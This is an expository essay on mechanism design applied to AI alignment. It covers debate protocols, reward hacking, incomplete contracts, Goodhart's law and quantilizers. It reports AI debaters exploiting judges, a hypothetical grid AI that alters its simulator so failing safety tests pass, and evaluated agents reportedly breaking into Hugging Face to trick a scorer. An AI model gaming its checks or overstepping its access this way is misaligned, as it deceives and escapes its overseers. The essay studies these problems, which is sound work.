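In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness of debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose the second debater knows from a bank balance that a ledger's total is wrong, but neither debater knows which entry is false. She has to guess which half contains the false entry in every round, so she will find it only once in 1,024 debates. She can truthfully say that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct ledger. She could find the error in a ledger by checking every receipt, but finding the flaw in a long scientific argument may take more computing power than any system has.

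Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) replied with a new set of rules in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator can respond without finding the false entry by giving every entry a probability of 1,023/1,024. A prover who doesn't know which entry is false can't show that any one estimate is wrong. But the total is right only if every entry is. Even if the errors were independent, these estimates would give that a probability of 37 per cent, so the prover has failed to establish the total.

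The solution works only if honest provers have stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates. A correct ledger is not a stable argument, because slight doubt about each of its 1,024 entries adds up to serious doubt about the total. An honest prover would need another argument, such as several independent checks of the total.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies two further limits. First, the estimator has a winning reply to every dishonest prover strategy, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. This Stackelberg guarantee is weaker than a single honest strategy that always works. Second, the guarantee holds only on average, so debaters may still be dishonest on a small share of questions, which could include the most important ones.

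*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes rules that make honesty a dominant strategy on every individual question. It argues that, to make further progress, theorists will have to drop an assumption common to all earlier work, that human judgement is a black box which a debate can consult but not look inside.

### Training debaters

A proof that honesty wins in equilibrium doesn't show that training will produce honest debaters. Training changes a system step by step in response to wins and losses, and it may stop at a strategy that only beats the current opponent or exploits the current judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that a dominant strategy is easier to reach. This seems plausible because the best way to argue then doesn't depend on what the opponent does, but it is a prediction that still has to be tested in training.

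The early experiments tested judges rather than training, with mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that short debates didn't improve judges' accuracy on questions about long passages when the judges couldn't see the full text. In a later experiment, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. This advantage may come from the debaters' access to quotations, and might not extend to questions where the judge lacks skill rather than information.

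One study found that people correct their judgements through debate but weaker AI models don't. This complicates other debate experiments, which often use a weak AI judge in place of a human, partly because training requires far more verdicts than people can give. If the two kinds of judge respond differently, results with an AI judge don't show whether debate would work with people.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* more directly tested the conjecture that lying puts a debater at a disadvantage. It found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they already believed. This supports the conjecture, but a model that believes something false would have the same advantage as one that believes something true.

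Several groups have now trained models through debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* describes work by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in which training a model to debate itself made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy in mathematics with a weaker AI judge, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge, which is the kind of reward hacking that debate was supposed to prevent.

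*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives the most encouraging result. RLAIF is like RLHF, but with feedback from an AI. In ordinary RLAIF, accuracy rose and later collapsed as the model learned to exploit its judge. With debate training, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there for many more training steps, apparently because each debater had an incentive to expose the other's tricks. This stability is valuable because a developer who has no correct answers to check against can't see when a collapse begins, and so can't tell when to stop training.

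Accuracy under debate still levelled off below the accuracy the researchers achieved by rewarding correct answers directly. They could measure this gap only because their questions had known answers, and they call transfer to questions without known answers the most critical open problem.

Unreliable judges may be a particular obstacle to learning from debate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that slight noise in the judge's verdicts, or slight errors in the assumed model, can disproportionately reduce what a system learns. It also finds that competition between debaters can be worse for learning than cooperation. In the original argument for debate, honesty is an equilibrium because the debaters are opponents, so a designer who had them cooperate instead would need another reason to expect honest answers.

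## Where the assumptions fail

Honesty may win a debate in equilibrium, but training can fail to reach that equilibrium. Behaviour can also differ from theory under any other rule that a designer chooses for its equilibrium. Agents may not play best responses, or they may have actions the designer never considered. The designer may break its commitments, the agents may settle on a different equilibrium, and the objective may be wrong from the start.

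### Lying when honesty pays

People often misreport their preferences under strategyproof rules, even when their careers depend on the result. The best response under such a rule ought to be easy to find, since honesty is best whatever anyone else does.

In the United States, a national clearing house matches medical graduates with hospital training posts. It uses a version of deferred acceptance, the method Boston adopted for its schools, and applicants have practically nothing to gain from ranking posts falsely. In a survey by the economist Alex Rees-Jones, about 17 per cent of graduating students said their ranking had differed from their true preferences. Some may have done this only to accommodate a partner. But when Rees-Jones and Samuel Skowronek gave 1,714 students who had just gone through the match a similar task with money at stake, 23 per cent misreported.

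Records of real applications show the same thing. Some master's programmes in psychology in Israel offer places with and without a scholarship, and applicants rank the two separately. The scholarship has no conditions, so nobody has a good reason to prefer the place without it. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that roughly a fifth of the applicants who ranked such programmes ranked the unfunded place above the funded one or left out the funded one. In Hungary, university applicants can ask for a state-funded place on a course as well as a fee-paying one, at no extra charge. Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found that at least 10 per cent of applicants in 2013 passed up this chance of a tuition waiver worth thousands of dollars.

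These mistakes do less damage than you would expect from how common they are. When a reform made state-funded places in some Hungarian subjects harder to get, more applicants left them off their lists. Someone with almost no chance of a state-funded place loses almost nothing by not asking for it. But some of the mistakes were costly, and they moved state-funded places from richer students to poorer ones, which the rule's designers had not planned. Because of the mistakes, officials also can't treat the lists as a reliable record of what applicants want, even under a strategyproof rule.

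### Making honesty obvious

One remedy is to choose rules under which people can easily see that honesty is best. In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li defined a rule as obviously strategyproof if, at the first point where a person could depart from honesty, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. A bidder who values a painting at 80 might gain nothing by bidding 80, whereas she could gain almost 80 by bidding 60 if all the other bids are very low. To see that 80 is the better bid, she has to compare the two bids for every possible rival bid.

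In an ascending auction, she only has to decide whether to stay in as the price rises, and she can do this without thinking about her rivals. If she leaves when the price reaches 60, she gets nothing. If she stays until 80, the worst she can get is also nothing.

Li tested the idea with a game in which people choose prizes in a random order. In one version, they submitted rankings and a computer chose for them. In the other, they took turns picking from what was left. Honesty is a dominant strategy in both, but honest play would have led to a different outcome in about 36 per cent of the games with rankings and about 7 per cent of the games with turns.

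But requiring a method to be obviously strategyproof rules out many useful ones. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that deferred acceptance can't in general be run in a way that meets this standard. If a residency match or school district keeps deferred acceptance, its administrators have to rely on explaining it well.

### Voters who delegate too often

Many rules, including liquid democracy, have no dominant strategy, so people have to judge how others will behave. In liquid democracy, each person can vote on a question or hand the vote to someone better informed. A few European protest parties have used it for internal decisions.

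Delegating votes to an expert gives more weight to better judgment but removes independent opinions, so too much of it can make a group less accurate. Suppose five people vote independently on a question with a right answer. One is an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, and the others are each right 60 per cent of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is right 71.7 per cent of the time. If one person delegates to the expert, this rises to 72.0 per cent. If two delegate, the expert holds three of the five votes and decides alone, so the group is right only 70 per cent of the time.

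In *Liquid Democracy*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2024) proved that there is always an equilibrium in which some delegation beats majority rule. They then tested this prediction with 150 people, mostly students. Experts were right 70 per cent of the time. The others were right between 50 and 70 per cent of the time, and each of them knew their own accuracy.

| | Five voters, one expert | Fifteen voters, three experts |
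|---|---|---|
| Non-experts who delegate in equilibrium | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Right answers in that equilibrium | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Right answers under majority rule | 71.7% | 83.2% |

In equilibrium, only people whose information is close to a coin toss should delegate. People in the experiment delegated two to three times as often as they would in equilibrium. The groups did worse than they would have under majority rule. Groups of fifteen did 2.7 per cent worse, instead of the predicted 1.3 per cent better.

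The evidence that delegation did harm is weaker than the evidence that people overused it. In the groups of five, the experts happened to be right less often than expected and the non-experts more often, which accounts for much of the shortfall. Mooers and colleagues used their data to simulate 100,000 repeats of the experiment. When they compared only the decisions on which delegation and majority rule gave different results, majority rule did better in 85 per cent of the repeats with groups of five, but in only 67 per cent with groups of fifteen.

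When others delegate too much, a person's best response is to delegate less, so participants who delegated too much weren't simply responding to one another's mistakes. Mooers and colleagues suggest that someone who learns that she is right 55 per cent of the time and the expert 70 per cent compares those two numbers and forgets about everyone else. When people could abstain instead of delegating, they did so about as often as theory predicts, and their groups did about as well as under majority rule.

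In a second experiment, 550 people online judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, without knowing exactly how accurate they or the experts were. People again delegated far more often than others abstained, and again did worse than majority rule. They also greatly overestimated the experts. The experiment can't show how far people were from equilibrium, because the researchers didn't know what the participants believed, but it suggests that the first result did not come only from showing people exact percentages.

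A designer could have anticipated some of this by asking what happens when people don't play the equilibrium. In the groups of fifteen, the largest possible loss from delegating too much was more than six times the largest possible gain from delegating the right amount. Majority rule has a slightly worse equilibrium but doesn't depend on voters getting a difficult judgement right.

### Applicants with ordinary biases

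Scoring rules that account for gaming can also fail when people respond in unexpected ways. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers three psychological biases. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and exaggerate small probabilities. A classifier designed for perfectly rational applicants can err in either direction when applicants have these biases.

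The school that counts books sets its bar at 150 because it expects every family to buy up to 49 to reach it. If families hate spending money and will buy fewer, the school rejects some deserving children, just as it does when families are poorer. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence, because the school guards against gaming that doesn't happen. If families are so afraid of rejection that they will buy up to 69, the school admits children from homes with 81 to 100 books, who don't deserve places. This is under-defence. When both kinds of family apply, no single bar can sort the children correctly.

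Lv and colleagues propose training the classifier against a model of biased people, and report that this works well on synthetic and real-world datasets. But the designer needs to know which biases applicants have and how strong they are. Measuring responses directly, as Björkegren and colleagues did with phone users in Kenya, doesn't require choosing a psychological theory, but it costs more.

### Actions missing from the list

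Even perfectly rational agents can defeat a rule if they have an action the designer left out. Economists have studied a similar problem in incomplete contracts, which leave some situations unsettled because the parties couldn't foresee them, describe them precisely or prove to a court that they had occurred. In practice almost all contracts are incomplete.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, and later Hart and John Moore, argued that the important question is then who has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose a supplier could spend 30 on developing a part worth 50 to a manufacturer, but nobody can describe the part in advance, so the two have to bargain over the price afterwards. If the manufacturer owns the design and the supplier can't sell the part to anyone else, they split the 50 equally. The supplier gets 25, which doesn't cover its costs, so it doesn't develop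 the part. If the supplier owns the design and could sell the part elsewhere for 20, it gets that 20 plus half of the remaining 30, which comes to 35, so it goes ahead. Ownership gives the supplier a reason to invest without anyone having to list the possible parts.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that the objective a developer gives an AI system is an incomplete contract too. An employee told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gaps. An AI system can't rely on law and custom in this way unless developers build that ability in.

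Some missing actions attack the measurement itself. For example, Wang and Huang conjecture that a capable system may try to confuse its evaluator. According to investigators at METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI agents being evaluated on a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

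### A contract for unknown actions

A designer who can't list every action the agent could take may still be able to guarantee a minimum result. Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that paying the agent a fixed share of output can do this.

Suppose the principal knows of one action, which produces an average output of 100 and costs the agent 25. The agent may have other actions that the principal doesn't know about. If the agent gets half the output, the known action leaves it with 50 − 25 = 25 on average, so it will choose another action only if that leaves it with at least 25. Since no action has a negative cost, the agent's half of the output must then average at least 25. The principal gets the other half, so it also receives at least 25 on average, whichever action the agent chooses.

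With a share s, the same reasoning shows that average output must be at least 100 − 25/s, so the principal is sure of

(1 − s)(100 − 25/s).

| Agent's share | Principal's income from the known action | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 20 | 13.8 |

A principal who believed the known action was the only one would offer 25 per cent, just enough to cover the agent's cost. But the agent would then gain nothing from the work, so it would prefer a free action even if that action produced almost nothing. Offering half lowers the principal's expected income by 25 but provides the best guarantee.

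Other contracts can leave the principal with just as much under the known action but guarantee far less. Suppose the principal pays a bonus of 50 for an output of at least 50. The agent still earns 25 from the known action and the principal still keeps 50. But if the agent finds a free way to produce exactly 50, the bonus equals the whole output and the principal gets nothing. Carroll proved that no contract, however complicated, guarantees the principal more than the best fixed share, provided that payments can't be negative and both sides care only about average payoffs.

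The guarantee holds only if output is the principal's actual goal and the principal measures it accurately. If the agent can fake an output of 100 without effort, it collects 50, and the principal loses 50 because it receives nothing real in return. A call centre that paid staff in proportion to the number of calls would be guaranteed a minimum number of calls, but the service could still be bad.

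The guarantee also assumes that the agent has no other motive. If some unlisted action brings it slightly more than 25 in private satisfaction, it may choose that action and produce nothing. A fixed share therefore protects the principal against unknown methods of doing the job, but not against an agent that has unknown aims or can influence the scorer.

### Changing the rule afterwards

A rule influences people through what they expect, so after they have acted, the designer may prefer to drop it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave an example in 1977. A government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain can announce that it will never build flood defences there. If people believe this, nobody builds houses there. But once there are houses, defences become worth the money, so people who foresee this will build anyway.

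*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies principals who don't know an agent's payoffs and must learn the best rule by repeatedly observing how the agent responds. An agent who knows this may act against its immediate interest to mislead the principal.

Suppose a seller charges 60 a month for a service that a customer values at 80. If she buys it, the seller will conclude that she can pay more and raise the price permanently to 80. If she refuses, the seller will cut it permanently to 40. Buying gains her 20 this month and nothing afterwards, while refusing gains her nothing this month and 40 in every later month. If she values each month's gain at 90 per cent of the previous month's, those later gains are worth 360 to her now, so she refuses.

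The seller can get a truthful answer by committing to react slowly. If the price changes only after D months, the customer still loses 20 today by refusing, but her later gains are worth 400 × 0.9ᴰ. If the delay is 29 months, those gains are worth less than 20, so she buys. The seller gives up more than two years of higher prices by waiting. A more patient customer would require a longer delay.

Haghtalab and colleagues design learning methods that react slowly enough to discourage such deception but still learn reasonably fast. In their pricing model, if the seller knows how patient the customer is, the seller's total loss compared with charging the best price from the start grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, plus a term for the customer's patience. The average loss per round therefore approaches zero. A principal who expects to revise a rule can keep much of the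 benefit of commitment by committing to how the rule will be revised.

### Agents who act together

Several agents may gain by acting together even when none could gain alone, and a rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy can help them collude. Suppose two bidders value a painting at 80 and 60, and they agree before a second-price auction that the second will bid nothing. The first bids 80, wins and pays nothing instead of 60. She can then reward her partner privately. The partner gains nothing by cheating, because he would have to bid more than 80 to win and would then pay 80 for a painting he values at 60.

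The same agreement is fragile in a first-price auction because the first bidder has to bid close to nothing to profit from it, and her partner can then outbid her and get a painting worth 60 for very little. A seller who suspects collusion may therefore prefer the first-price auction, although it gives each bidder a reason to bid below her value. The seller can instead set a minimum price. A minimum of 50 limits the two colluding bidders' total saving to 10, but the seller risks not selling the painting if it is worth less than 50 to everyone.

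### Which equilibrium

The voting experiment with abstention also shows how much can depend on which equilibrium people reach. With fifteen voters, Mooers and colleagues found three.

| What the twelve non-experts do | Right answers |
|---|---|
| All vote | 83.2% |
| Abstain if right less than 58% of the time | 84.9% |
| All abstain | 78.4% |

If everyone else votes, a non-expert's vote matters only when the other fourteen voters are split seven to seven. Even weak information is then better than a coin toss, so she votes. If all the other non-experts abstain, she can affect the result only when the three experts are split two to one, by siding with the lone expert and forcing a tie. The two experts who agree are more likely to be right than she and the third expert are, so she abstains.

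The participants came close to the best of the three equilibria without the designer's help, which is encouraging for the fourth premise. However, about 10 per cent of votes went against the voter's own information, and this seems to have cancelled most of the small gain. In a plurality election, by contrast, voters can end up with a candidate most of them would prefer to replace. A designer can test a new rule on a small scale to see which equilibrium people reach, or choose a rule that has only one equilibrium.

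### A perfect answer to the wrong question

None of these remedies helps if the designer's objective is wrong. An equilibrium concept predicts behaviour from a rule and the agents' payoffs, and the designer then ranks the predicted results by an objective. If that objective leaves out the real goal, a better theory of behaviour only helps the designer get more of whatever the objective counts.

Suppose the call centre's manager mistakes the number of calls for the goal and sets a bonus rate of 1 instead of 0.4. The manager correctly predicts how the staff will behave and calculates a surplus of 0.625, which would be the first best if the number of calls were the goal. Measured against the true goal, the result is worse than paying no bonus.

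Assistance games and debate try to account for the real goal, but they have the difficulties already described. Some researchers instead recommend accepting that the objective will be wrong and limiting how hard an AI system pursues it.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system will produce a catastrophe under almost any fixed objective that judges it only by outcomes.

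In one hypothetical example, an AI system manages an electricity grid's software and tries to minimise power cuts while passing simulated safety tests. Most of the grid's power cuts happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the system loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not forbid every possible trick in advance. A system that took random actions would be harmless, because damaging a grid in this way takes skill.

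Their definition of catastrophe therefore compares a system that acts without any information with one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary objective. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, while a highly capable robot with a random goal might make large changes to the world. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold chosen between the levels these two systems reach.

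Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's true preferences a safe objective must contain. Roughly, it is

(bits needed to identify one safe outcome) × (number of safe outcomes needed).

The designer needs several outcomes because they don't know which ones the system will be able to bring about. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer needs a list of about a million. At 10 bits each, that is 10 million bits, or a little more than a megabyte.

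Marklund and colleagues expect the true figure to be impossibly large. In their example of a coding agent, an outcome is the whole series of requests, data and logs that the agent will ever see. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries. But by their own formula, the figure depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one, so it would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. Nobody has measured how rare they are, so the theorem shows more clearly what the danger depends on than how large it is.

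The theorem also needs strong assumptions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the system learns about its environment.
- The system then learns how its environment works and maximises the objective perfectly.
- Which outcomes are attainable has nothing to do with which are valuable.
- Knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others.

Marklund and colleagues relax the last assumption by letting groups of outcomes share the same value, and argue that as much information may still be needed. But in this version, knowing about one group still reveals nothing about another. In practice, someone who learns that people hate power cuts can guess that they also hate floods. The first assumption excludes systems that keep learning what people want, which Marklund and colleagues consider a promising alternative. They also acknowledge that today's systems usually stop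 training before release and don't explicitly maximise an outcome-based objective afterwards.

They then show that a limited system with very little information about people's preferences can still do better than one that acts without any. The system maximises λ times its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy. For any amount of information, however small, some objective and some λ give a better result than the starting policy, but the theorem doesn't give a method for finding them. Developers already use similar limits when they penalise a language model for moving far from its original version, or stop its training early.

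### Errors with long tails

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make a similar recommendation in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, but for different reasons. Contrary to common belief, a trained system never fully satisfies its training objective, because it can't represent every possible solution, sees only limited data and stops training before finding the best solution available. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developer wants. For both reasons, the system won't do exactly what the developer intended.

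Whether this difference, the error in the score, becomes dangerous depends on how often it is very large. Maier and colleagues draw on mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, which compares how common extreme values of the goal and of the error are (the tails of their distributions). If extreme values of the goal are more common, choosing higher scores keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores mostly reflect error, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful.

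To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer picks the highest-scoring of several options, whose true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the first case, every score contains a normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. In the other cases, one option in a thousand has an error in the hundreds, and the rest have none. The table gives the average true value of the chosen option.

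| Number of options | Normal errors | Rare, huge errors | Rare, huge errors on options worth −5 on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −5.0 |

Searching more options always helps with normal errors, but with rare, huge errors it helps only until the search is large enough to find one. A developer who has tested only 100 options gets no warning of this from the scores, because there is a 90 per cent chance that none of those options has an error.

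Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance where the turning point is, because they can't write down the true goal and so can't measure the errors. They think harmful errors are a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since its objectives leave so much out. They add that highly optimised systems will tend to preserve themselves and resist control, because this helps with almost any objective, and that people could then permanently lose control of them. They therefore want a firm limit on optimisation, set either by stopping training early or by restricting the system's size and design.

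The mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions, and the claim that AI systems fall on the harmful side is a judgement rather than a theorem. Also, if nobody can locate the turning point, a given limit could come after it, or could sacrifice a great deal of value for no reason.

### Choosing at random among good options

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a more precise kind of limit. It picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 1 per cent of the options that a trusted process would generate, instead of taking the option with the highest score. No kind of option then becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted process.

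In the example with rare errors, one option in a thousand has a huge error. At worst, all of these options score in the top 1 per cent, where they make up a tenth of the options. The quantilizer therefore picks an affected option at most 10 per cent of the time, however many options there are and however large the errors. The average true value of its choice is about 2.4 if the errors are harmless, and about 1.9 if the affected options are worth −5. Taking the highest score out of 10,000 options would give 0 in the first case and −5 in the second.

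With a fixed λ, the penalty in Marklund and colleagues' model doesn't give this protection, because a large enough error in the score can outweigh any penalty. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so an error of 900 does no more harm than one of 100.

With normal errors, this protection lowers the value of the quantilizer's choice to about 1.9, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000 options. The protection also depends on the trusted process already being fairly safe. If one option in a thousand were a disaster, the quantilizer could have a 10 per cent chance of choosing it, which would be far too high. A quantilizer also can't easily find solutions that the trusted process would almost never produce, and those may be the solutions people want from a very capable system.

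### Whether proxy errors have to be fatal

A more hopeful view is that an imperfect proxy can be good enough if its error stays within a margin that depends on how capable the system is. The margin shrinks as systems become more capable and find ways to raise the score without doing what people want. But more capable systems may also be better at learning what people want, which can improve the proxies. The outcome then depends on whether the proxies improve faster than the margin shrinks.

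Whether an imperfect proxy is dangerous is therefore an empirical question. Pessimists reply that a proxy can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right, so anyone who relies on one should have to show that it is accurate enough. That demand is reasonable for a system that could do irreversible harm, but less convincing when the system's owner can watch the results and correct the proxy in time.

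Some evidence suggests that developers can predict, in a controlled setting, when optimising a proxy starts to make the true outcome worse. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judgement. When they optimised language models against the small reward models, the score from the large model first rose and then fell, following a regular curve that depended on the size of the small model. But they could plot that curve only because they could consult the large model at any point, and developers have no such perfect judge of what people want.
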